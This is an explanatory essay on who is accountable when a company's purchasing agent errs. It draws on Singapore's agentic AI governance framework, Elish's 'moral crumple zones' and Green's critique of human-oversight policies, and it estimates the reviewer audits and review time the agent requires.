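Singapore has gone further than most countries in describing who should do what. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the country's framework for agents on 22 January, and the regulator IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is non-binding guidance. It states that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do, and that nobody can continuously watch every agent when there are many.

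IMDA illustrates the division of work with an agent that drafts report sections at the accounting firm PwC in Singapore. The right-hand column shows how a company might apply the same division to its equipment buyer.

| Role at PwC | Responsibility | Equivalent for equipment purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate and ensures human oversight | Head of purchasing |
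| Technology risk team | Advises on risks, access and controls | Security and internal control staff |
| Development team | Builds and monitors the system and manages model changes | IT department |
| Users and specialists | Review and approve each draft before use | Purchasing clerks |

PwC's task is easier to supervise because a person reviews every draft before anyone relies on it. Many of the equipment buyer's orders go out without review, so more of the responsibility has to rest with the owner, who decided which orders would skip it.

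IMDA also advises companies to audit the reviewers. If reviewers respond very quickly or rarely reject or change what the agent proposes (a low override rate), they may be approving without reading. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 orders a month, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, and notices half of the faults. In 37% of months, the reviewer would find nothing to reject and would have the same record as someone who approves everything unread. Companies can distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

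### Why the nearest person gets the blame

The last person who clicked "approve" may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can absorb the blame for the system's failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

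One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested to the operators that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. A purchasing clerk who reads "supplier cleared" has the same problem, because the message doesn't show whether the supplier was actually cleared.

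An inbox can make this worse because it records the clerk's name, the time and the decision. An investigator who finds that the clerk approved the order in 16 seconds may look no further. A record of what the clerk saw on screen could lead to a fairer conclusion.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and by shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employees who operate it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

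Green wrote about governments. People often can't escape a government's decisions, so those decisions need more public justification than a company's purchase of laser cutters. The same mechanism can work in an office. A manager who would never let an agent with a 5% error rate place orders alone might accept it if a clerk has to approve the orders. If the clerk catches half of the errors, 2.5% of the orders will still be faulty, and the approval will mainly have made the project easier to defend.

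These are strong arguments against giving people responsibility without control, but a company still needs a named person who can stop the agent at short notice, decide whether to accept a new model and answer when OFAC or an auditor calls. If no one has that job, purchasing can blame IT, IT can blame the vendor, and the vendor can point to its contract. COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner who is accountable for the results and has the authority to make changes. That meets Elish's objection fairly well, as long as the owner is the head of purchasing and not the clerk on duty.

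### What the accountable person needs

The owner must have the authority to switch the agent off, lower its limits and return purchases to manual approval without first persuading the people who wanted the savings. The owner must also be able to refuse or postpone a model update, though the vendor contract may not allow this. A clerk needs less authority but must be able to reject an order or ask for more information without having to prove the agent wrong. A department head who can overrule the clerk whenever a delivery is urgent should take responsibility for the order.

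The time needed for review is easier to calculate. At six minutes each, the equipment buyer's 240 monthly items take 24 hours. Checking 40 finished purchases for half an hour each takes another 20. The total of 44 hours is about a quarter of a full-time job, not counting time spent investigating faults or testing new models. If a company adds this work to a clerk's existing duties without removing any, the review it relies on will probably not happen.

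A reviewer needs the documents behind each decision and a list of what the agent did not check. The owner needs to see what share of planted errors the reviewers catch and what faults turn up in finished purchases, and to be told of every change to the model or its instructions. IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. For an order to a new supplier, one sentence on why the supplier is acceptable would take a minute to write and would show later whether the clerk had the right facts.

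An owner who lacks any of this should say so in writing. If management then keeps the agent running, the record will show who accepted the risk.
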